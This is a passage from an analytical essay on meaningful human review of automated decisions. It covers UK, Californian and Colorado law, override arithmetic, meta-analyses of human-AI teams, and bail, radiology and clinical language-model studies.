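The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation acts on it. The ICO says occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. Neither designing the system nor entering the data counts as involvement in its decisions. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

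Utah's prescription pilot would cross this threshold in phase two, when doctors would still review every renewal, but only after the AI had decided. On the ICO's reading, the AI would have made those decisions alone.

Because every case must be reviewed, a regulator could check an office's claims with simple arithmetic. Suppose a council proposes 5,000 refusals a month and has two reviewers, each with 150 hours for the work. Together they have 18,000 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per refusal. If reading the documents and phoning the claimant takes 20 minutes, they can properly review 900 cases, and at least 4,100 refusals go out without that much attention. The council might reply that many cases are simple, but it would have to show which ones.

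Some of the ICO's examples are less demanding than its list. In one, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. But the data might not show that the clock was wrong or that the employee had permission to start late. The draft would be clearer if the manager also had to ask the employee.

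The draft also excludes some automated outcomes altogether. When a shop accepts only certain payment cards, its till merely applies a choice the shop has already made. The ICO sees no separate decision by the system, because the system doesn't evaluate anything about the customer. That reasoning makes sense for payment cards but is harder to accept for benefits, where an official could argue that software comparing an income with a legal limit merely applies a rule that Parliament set. Robodebt was close to the boundary between applying a rule and making a decision. Its defenders could have called the averaging a human rule, and its victims could have answered that the software was assigning them income they had never earned. The victims' argument seems better in substance, but the draft doesn't settle the question.

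### California and Colorado

American states have used several thresholds in quick succession for when a decision counts as automated. California's privacy regulations, for example, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a human reviewer takes a system outside this definition only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, financial services or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027.

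This resembles the British list, but an earlier draft by California's regulators would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the human used as a key factor. The regulators dropped those words in 2025, after businesses objected. As a result, a landlord whose employee carefully reads each application can rely heavily on a tenant-screening score without giving applicants the notice and rights that the regulations require for automated decisions.

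A business that automates a decision normally has to let people opt out, but it is exempt from this requirement if it offers an appeal to a qualifying human. It can therefore involve a person either before the decision or after it. An appeal may be of little use to someone applying for a flat if another tenant has already moved in.

For dismissals and discipline, California has since adopted a stricter law. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader version, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law uses two thresholds, as the National Law Review explains. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and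 that a person checked the result.

The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might say that a productivity score was one of five things its manager considered, even if the manager would never have looked at the other four without the score. The Act partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Uber's drivers had to fight for years to find out what the reviewers in Kraków had done, but under this Act an employer who kept no record of the review would have trouble defending itself.

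The corroboration could still be weak, because the Act lets the reviewer rely on either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If a warehouse worker's broken scanner records only half her parcels, a manager could reread the scanner data and wrongly conclude that she was slow, without asking her colleagues, who knew the scanner was broken. The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

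Colorado's law covers much more advice. Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies to systems that "materially influence" consequential decisions. On an ordinary reading, a score can materially influence a caseworker's decision even when the caseworker decides carefully and independently. The bill replaced a 2024 law about systems that were a "substantial factor" in such decisions, and its requirements begin on 1 January 2027.

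The duties are correspondingly modest. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for certain data about herself, correct mistakes, and request meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of rejected applicants could easily argue that this qualifier lets it review only a few of them. Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, known limitations and suitable human review.

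Colorado can't yet enforce any of this. The federal government joined a lawsuit against the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 the court approved an agreed order that stops the state's attorney general from investigating companies or taking other enforcement action. The order also covers the replacement law, and it protects anything a company does until 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The plaintiff has 28 days to request one after Colorado adopts its detailed regulations, which the state was still writing in the autumn. The law remains valid, as Legal 500 notes, so companies have to prepare for duties that the attorney general may be unable to enforce when they begin.

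### Naming the decider, or testing the software

Lawmakers can avoid arguing about how much a machine contributed to a decision by specifying who must make it. California did this for health insurance with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers often approve or refuse treatment according to whether it is medically necessary. Under the Act, an AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Insurers can still use software in the process, but a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

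The Act seems to allow quick automated approvals, because its prohibition covers outcomes that hurt the patient. Sheehy and Ng propose the same division for benefits.

But naming the person who decides doesn't ensure that they read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Each refusal carried a doctor's name, as many state laws already required. SB 1120 improves on a signature requirement by listing what the clinician must consider. An insurer that allowed 1.2 seconds per case could hardly claim to have complied, but someone would still have to obtain the timings to show that it hadn't.

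Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional and may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart rhythms. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, because the maker must not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendations.

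For example, a program might suggest a lower dose of a drug and show the patient's kidney results, the guideline it applied and the limits of the evidence. The doctor can check this reasoning against what she knows about the patient. If the program only displayed "reduce dose: 87", she would have nothing to check, and the program would probably not qualify. In guidance from 2022, the FDA also excluded software for urgent decisions because the doctor would have no time to review the reasoning. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026.

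This exemption depends on what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, whereas the British and Californian privacy tests depend on what the reviewer does. A program with excellent explanations can therefore stay exempt even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. That is a reasonable way to regulate a manufacturer, who can't watch every doctor, but it leaves hospitals to make sure that someone uses the explanations.

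### One refusal under eight thresholds

Several of these laws would not apply to the council. The Californian privacy rules cover businesses, SB 947 covers employers, and the two medical rules cover healthcare. The table shows how each law's wording would apply to the woman's claim if it covered housing benefit. In the middle column, the caseworker signs the refusal without reading the file. In the last column, he checks her current income and decides for himself, with the score of 87 in front of him.

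| Threshold | The system refuses her | The caseworker signs unread | The caseworker checks, then decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR: "solely" | Applies | Applies, if she can show the review was a token | Doesn't apply |
| SCHUFA: "draws strongly" on a bought-in score | Applies | Applies | Applies only if the score still largely settles the result |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
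| California privacy rules: "replace or substantially replace" | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| California SB 947: "solely" or "primarily" | Forbidden | Forbidden, since nobody corroborated the score | Allowed, with a notice if he relied primarily on the score |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Applies | Applies | Probably applies, if the score affected his decision |
| California SB 1120: a qualified person must decide | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
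| US clinical software: a professional can review the basis | Not exempt | Exempt, if the software shows its basis | Exempt, on the same condition |

The council hasn't necessarily broken the law just because the law applies. In Britain it could still refuse her automatically if it provided the safeguards, and in Colorado it would mainly owe her information and a chance to have the decision reviewed.

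The laws agree on how to treat an automatic refusal, and nearly all of them treat the same way a refusal that someone signs without reading. They disagree most about a caseworker who does his job but has seen the score. Exempting his decisions is sensible if his judgment is independent, but if the score has influenced how he read the file, only the laws with broader thresholds protect the claimant.

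### How the word "advisory" changes the rules

A vendor can describe the same software as deciding claims or as supporting caseworkers. The description matters legally where a rule depends on intended use, as the American exemption for clinical software does, but it matters less elsewhere. SCHUFA described its scores as information for lenders and still lost in court, as did Uber, which had a team of reviewers.

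A council can stay outside the British rules on automated decisions by adding a caseworker who meets the ICO's criteria. Article 22C then doesn't require the council to tell the claimant about an automated decision or offer a further human review. This is fair if the caseworker really judges the claim, because the claimant has already had the human attention that the safeguards were meant to secure. The law also gives the council a reason to pay for a caseworker to do this.

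If the caseworker only signs, the council saves his time and avoids the safeguards as long as nobody finds out. The woman will struggle to find out, because the council only has to tell her about automated decisions, and it says this one wasn't automated. To prove that the review was a sham, she needs records that the council may refuse to give her because it claims the review was real. She can request her personal data or complain to the regulator, but first she has to suspect that a score exists.

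Legislators can avoid this circularity by attaching some duties to the use of a system, whoever makes the final decision. Colorado does this by requiring notice after an adverse decision. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, also cover systems that only support an official. SB 947 requires the employer to prove what happened, and following the ICO's advice to record each reviewer's involvement would at least leave evidence for a court.

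Broad thresholds also have drawbacks. As offices add AI to their ordinary software, it will have some influence on more and more decisions, and people will soon stop reading a notice that appears in every refusal letter. If a council has to send that notice even when its caseworker did his job properly, it also has less reason to let him do so. Colorado limits the burden by requiring little, while the EU can justify a near-prohibition because "solely" covers relatively few decisions. If the EU kept that prohibition but used Colorado's threshold, a caseworker could hardly use a score at all.

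The content of the notice therefore matters more than how many people receive it. The woman would learn almost nothing from "We used an automated tool to help assess your claim." If she read instead that the score relied on wages from a job that ended last month, and that the caseworker had not opened her dismissal letter, she would know what to send and what to complain about.

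## Does giving a person the last word improve decisions?

A caseworker who reads the file before signing will sometimes overrule the score, and this helps claimants only if he is right often enough when he does. For a yes-or-no decision, overruling the score reduces the number of errors only if he is right more than half the time when he does it.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The caseworker overrides a share *r* of its suggestions, and the AI was right in a share *q* of those. Overriding a correct suggestion creates a mistake, so he loses *rq*. Overriding a wrong suggestion removes a mistake, so he gains *r*(1 − *q*). Together, he and the AI are right in a share

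*a* + *r*(1 − 2*q*).

When an AI advises a person on yes-or-no decisions, the person's overrides raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than half of them. For example, if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person overrides one suggestion in ten, joint accuracy falls to 86 per cent when 70 per cent of the overridden suggestions were right, and rises to 94 per cent when only 30 per cent were right.

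Overriding the AI in the right cases is harder than it sounds. This AI is wrong in one case in ten, so a caseworker who overrode it at random would have a *q* of 0.9 and reduce accuracy to 82 per cent. To improve accuracy, he has to pick cases in which the AI is wrong more than five times as often as usual. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, that threshold would rise to 25 times. Choosing among several options is harder still, because a doctor who correctly rejects one diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

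Giving a person the last word can't raise or lower accuracy by more than the rate at which they override the system. Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode just under 1% of results, so their overrides could have changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a council might consider a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment. Suppose the caseworker sees 1,000 claims and changes 100 of the AI's refusals to awards, and the AI was right about 70 of them. Accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. But if a wrongful payment counts as one point of harm and a wrongful refusal as four, he has done more good than harm, because he prevented 30 wrongful refusals (120 points) and caused 70 wrongful payments (70 points).

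If a wrongful refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrongful payment, changing a refusal to an award helps when *q* is below *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.8 here. Changing an award to a refusal helps only when *q* is below 1/(*k* + 1), or 0.2. The caseworker can therefore overturn a refusal on fairly weak evidence, but needs strong evidence to overturn an award.

In Utah's prescription pilot, the first physician doubted about nine in 100 recommended renewals, but a second physician found six of those nine appropriate. If the second physician was right, letting the first block all nine would have prevented three wrong renewals and needlessly delayed six appropriate ones, lowering accuracy from 97 to 94 per cent. This would still have been worth doing if a wrong renewal is more than twice as bad as a needless delay.

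### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together perform better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the AI's role was mostly advisory.

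The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into an *effect size* called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. Zero means no difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

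*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. This time AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the agents will rerun the analysis as new studies appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
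| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second comparison is slightly too strict, because the higher of two scores, chosen after the results are in, partly reflects luck, and an organisation may not know beforehand whether people or AI are better.

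The comparison that matters depends on whether an organisation is allowed to automate the decision. A Californian health insurer must have a clinician decide before it refuses care, so it mainly needs to know whether the clinician does better with the software than without it. A council that is free to automate also needs to know whether its caseworkers make the system's decisions worse. Most studies can't be used to check this, since only about 9 per cent of the effect sizes in the 2026 analysis come with a measurement of the AI alone.

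The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = +0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right about 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits both results, but they didn't test it.

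A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so the override formula applies. Accuracy fell by four points, which means *r*(1 − 2*q*) was −0.04. If people overrode a fifth of the AI's answers, for example, the AI was right in 60 per cent of those cases.

The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does (−0.27), and better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain for creative work could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't.

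### How far the averages apply

The averages combine results from doctors reading scans with results from students and online workers doing short paid tasks. In the 2024 analysis, about 98 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. A council therefore can't conclude that its caseworkers will make a system 0.23 worse, because they might make it much better or much worse, depending on the task and how good they are at it.

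Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the 2024 analysis mostly covers simple systems that predate current language models. The 2026 analysis partly answers that objection, because it found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Its weakest point is the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone, which rests on 54 experiments. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, so the figures don't show that people have become worse at working with AI since 2024. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits from AI help, possibly because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Spot checks of the AI agents' work went well, but the researchers did the human checks themselves, on samples of 30 papers.

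Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Under those conditions, people can't learn when the AI is reliable.

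Ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. In those conditions, people working with AI scored +0.12 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 in the other conditions. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study assigned this feedback at random, so the difference could have another cause. Still, it is a reasonable argument against assuming that the poor average result reflects a permanent limit in people.

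It may be less reassuring for the council. Its caseworkers handle thousands of claims, so they get plenty of practice, but they seldom find out whether a refusal was right.

### The missing outcomes

An audit may reveal that the council wrongly paid someone, but a wrongful refusal may leave no trace if the person doesn't appeal. A caseworker who often overrides refusals will therefore accumulate visible errors, while a colleague who lets every refusal stand may appear to make none.

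The same problem arises in bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he misses a hearing or is arrested again, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. An algorithm might have released some of the defendants she jailed, so nobody can directly measure how well it would have performed in her place.

Leaving out the detained defendants doesn't solve this, because the defendants whom judges released may differ from those with similar scores whom they detained. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges with an algorithm under two extreme assumptions, that all the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released and that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption.

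They got around the problem by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less by chance. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, and one judge's decisions could fill the gaps in another's record.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The algorithm, releasing the same number, would pick the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those 80, so their outcomes are missing. But other judges released nearly everyone with low scores, and their records show roughly how often such people misbehave. The researchers plotted each judge's results for the low-score group and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release the whole group. They used this to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm and compared it with the judge's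 own.

Comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge counts as worse than the algorithm only if the people she releases misbehave more often than the same number of people chosen by the algorithm.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they overrode in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

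An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had picked defendants at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent.

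Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody, which implies that the defendants they jailed were on average less risky than those they released.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, for similar defendants, and neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who they were. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. The better judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case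 in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, points out that this evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only 62 judges. It also describes a laboratory study in which people predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm did. That result matches the meta-analyses.

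The bail study is strong evidence against letting people override an algorithm after a quick look at the same file. It is weaker evidence about decision-makers who talk to the person first, such as a caseworker who phones the woman about her old wages. The judges in the study usually made up their minds from the report, before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

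### Overrides for other reasons

The law in that city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct was a fair measure of their decisions. Elsewhere, judges may have good reasons for an override that accuracy doesn't measure. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist risk scores, describes a sentencing tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges systematically departed from it, which prevented some of that harm but also some of the tool's benefits. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on whether a court should punish someone more heavily because young people tend to reoffend.

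Discretion can also make things worse for the people a reform was meant to help. Kentucky officials introduced a bail algorithm partly to get more defendants released. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew, and overall releases didn't increase. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The council may therefore not have to choose between accurate overrides and fair ones, but it would have to check for both.

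The algorithm's recommendations may also weigh the two kinds of mistake badly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a widely used bail score, and suggests that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who overrides them to release people may make better decisions even if she is no better than the algorithm at predicting who will misbehave. The comparison in the bail study can't detect that benefit because, by design, it holds the release rate fixed.

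### Radiologists and the patient's history

In an experiment, researchers can control what people know, which they can't do with old court records. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

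The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet giving them its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average, while giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Their assessments improved when those predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers attribute this to errors in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

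Outcomes were missing here too, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, a patient usually gets it only if a radiologist suspects something. The researchers therefore used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. "Accurate" in this experiment means "agrees with the specialists", who could be wrong. The specialists had also read the clinical history, which may have made the history look somewhat more useful than it was. However, the results held up under several other definitions of the right answer.

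The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's prediction. The usual advisory arrangement, in which a radiologist sees the prediction and then decides, was rarely the best choice and came out worse overall than dividing the cases. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

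In the 2026 meta-analysis, too, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways. If the council divided its claims between the system and its caseworkers, the caseworkers could form their own view of a claim before they saw the score.

### Clinicians with language models

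The X-ray system was a specialised tool from 2019. Doctors can now ask a language model about almost anything, and trials of this have had mixed results.

In the best-known trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases, and half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, and graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

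Nobody has shown why the doctors gained so little. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found no clear advantage for doctors who pasted in the entire case over those who typed summaries or short questions, so giving the model incomplete information may not be the reason. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, as Goh and colleagues suggest, but the trial didn't test that.

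Other trials were more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors planned how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of joint and immune diseases. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without one. Nobody without the model diagnosed one of the cases correctly. The students had far more to gain than experienced doctors, since on their own they would have been wrong most of the time.

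In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, doctors who saw a model's ordinary answer were right 5 percentage points more often than those without it, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were right 2.5 points more often. Either difference could be due to chance.

All these trials used prepared cases, which somewhat favours the model because somebody has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and written it down. In the woman's case, the equivalent would be giving the council's system a file that already contained her dismissal letter. The 92 per cent therefore measures how well GPT-4 reasons from good notes, which doctors in a real clinic have to produce first.

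A trial in Kenya avoided this by using real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Clinical officers treat patients but are not doctors. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a language model inside the electronic patient record. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for two weeks. Independent experts then judged whether the treatment had failed.

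Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinician did not. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the model reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. They found no sign that the model had harmed anyone, and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

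When only about one treatment in fifty fails within two weeks, good advice can prevent few failures, and even a trial with thousands of patients may miss a real benefit. The Kenyan trial also had no group of patients treated by the model alone, so clinics can use its results to decide whether to give staff the tool, but not to judge whether the staff used it well.

### Knowing something the system doesn't

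A caseworker can improve a system's decisions even if he is less accurate than the system. Suppose that in 100 claims the system would be wrong about 10 and the caseworker about 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong about 2 claims, only the system is wrong about 8, which the caseworker could correct, and only the caseworker is wrong about 18. If he insists on his own view in all 26 disagreements, accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

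But suppose he overrides the system only when he has a document it lacks, such as a dismissal letter. He might then correct five of its eight mistakes and add one of his own. Joint accuracy rises to 94 per cent, although his own judgements are wrong twice as often as the system's overall. He helps because he can use the document to decide which disagreements to act on.

If the caseworker is also wrong about every claim the system gets wrong, then the system is right whenever they disagree, and every override he makes is a mistake.

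Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a condition for someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. In their basic model, the person and the AI each make a prediction that contains some error. The person wants a way of using the AI's prediction that is never worse than ignoring it, however good the AI turns out to be, and is sometimes better. Such a rule exists only if

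*γ* < *δv*.

Here *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors, *δ* is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is due to error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, *γ* is zero or negative, and any AI with some known minimum of skill can help. If they tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be better or the person worse to make up for it. A skilled person, with a small *v*, can be sure of gaining only if *γ* is small.

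Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with language models' predictions in forecasting and social science, and found that their errors tended to be correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. This makes complementarity harder to achieve in those fields, though we can't infer from this how often caseworkers and benefits software make the same mistakes.

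A caseworker is most likely to improve a decision when he can learn a fact that the system lacks. The clinical history helped radiologists for this reason, and the better bail judges seem to have made good use of such facts. If the council later lets its system read uploaded letters, that advantage will shrink, and he will have to learn other facts, perhaps by phoning. The weaker bail judges also had extra information, so having it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

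### Finding out whose overrides help

Michelle Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their current arrangement works. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. A council could do this without letting the system refuse anyone, by having caseworkers decide the claims and recording what the system would have decided.

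The council would still have to find out the missing outcomes. It could pick a random sample of finished claims, including refusals that nobody appealed, and have an experienced investigator establish each claimant's real circumstances without knowing the system's output or the caseworker's decision. Anyone wrongly refused would then get the money. The council could also use the results to calculate its caseworkers' *q*, which it can't do from appeals alone.

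Estimates for individual caseworkers would take longer. With 100 investigated overrides, the council could estimate one caseworker's *q* to within about ten percentage points. That is enough to tell a caseworker at 0.3, who improves the system's accuracy, from one at 0.7, who reduces it. For a caseworker at 0.45, the council would need about 400 investigated overrides to be reasonably sure that he was improving accuracy.

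## How should a system be built if people are to accept or reject its advice?

If the council finds that some caseworkers' overrides make its decisions worse, it should check what their screens show before it retrains those caseworkers or takes the decisions away from them. A caseworker who opens the woman's claim and sees a red 87, a button marked "refuse" and no sign of her dismissal letter will probably refuse her, even if he is good at judging claims.

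Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat checking a system's output as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and steps in when he has seen enough. This works only if the cues are available and he notices them and interprets them correctly. A dismissal letter, for example, doesn't help him if it is in another department's database, if he has to open four folders to find it, or if he reads it and assumes that the woman who was dismissed has since found another job.

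### How review fails

Automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to look for such cues and can make him miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely on a system too much, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces the bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias in a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites. They had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 50 cases, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The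 experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway a radiologist, but not how much harm this does in practice.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people are especially likely to do this after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In one task, participants predicted how well business students had done and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In a later experiment by the same researchers, about half the participants used a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70 per cent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to two points.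 People may therefore be more willing to take advice if they are allowed to reject it.

A caseworker can also follow the system for some claimants and ignore it for others. *Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands, using simulated decisions about teachers' contracts, in a study published in 2023. A group of 904 participants was more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern didn't reappear among 1,345 civil servants, but they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually alert to discrimination. The study therefore doesn't establish whether officials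 behave this way.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked 554 people, recruited online and paid for accuracy, to predict whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw the prediction of a pretrial risk algorithm. Those who did were still less accurate than the algorithm, and they used its predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm suggested a higher risk, it influenced them 26 per cent more for Black defendants than for white ones. They were also 36 per cent more likely to go above the algorithm's prediction for Black defendants. The participants were not judges, but judges in Kentucky also departed from their bail algorithm in ways that hurt Black defendants.

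An office that tries to reduce automation bias by telling staff to trust the system less may therefore end up with more algorithm aversion, or with distrust that mainly affects some claimants. It needs caseworkers to reject more of the system's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

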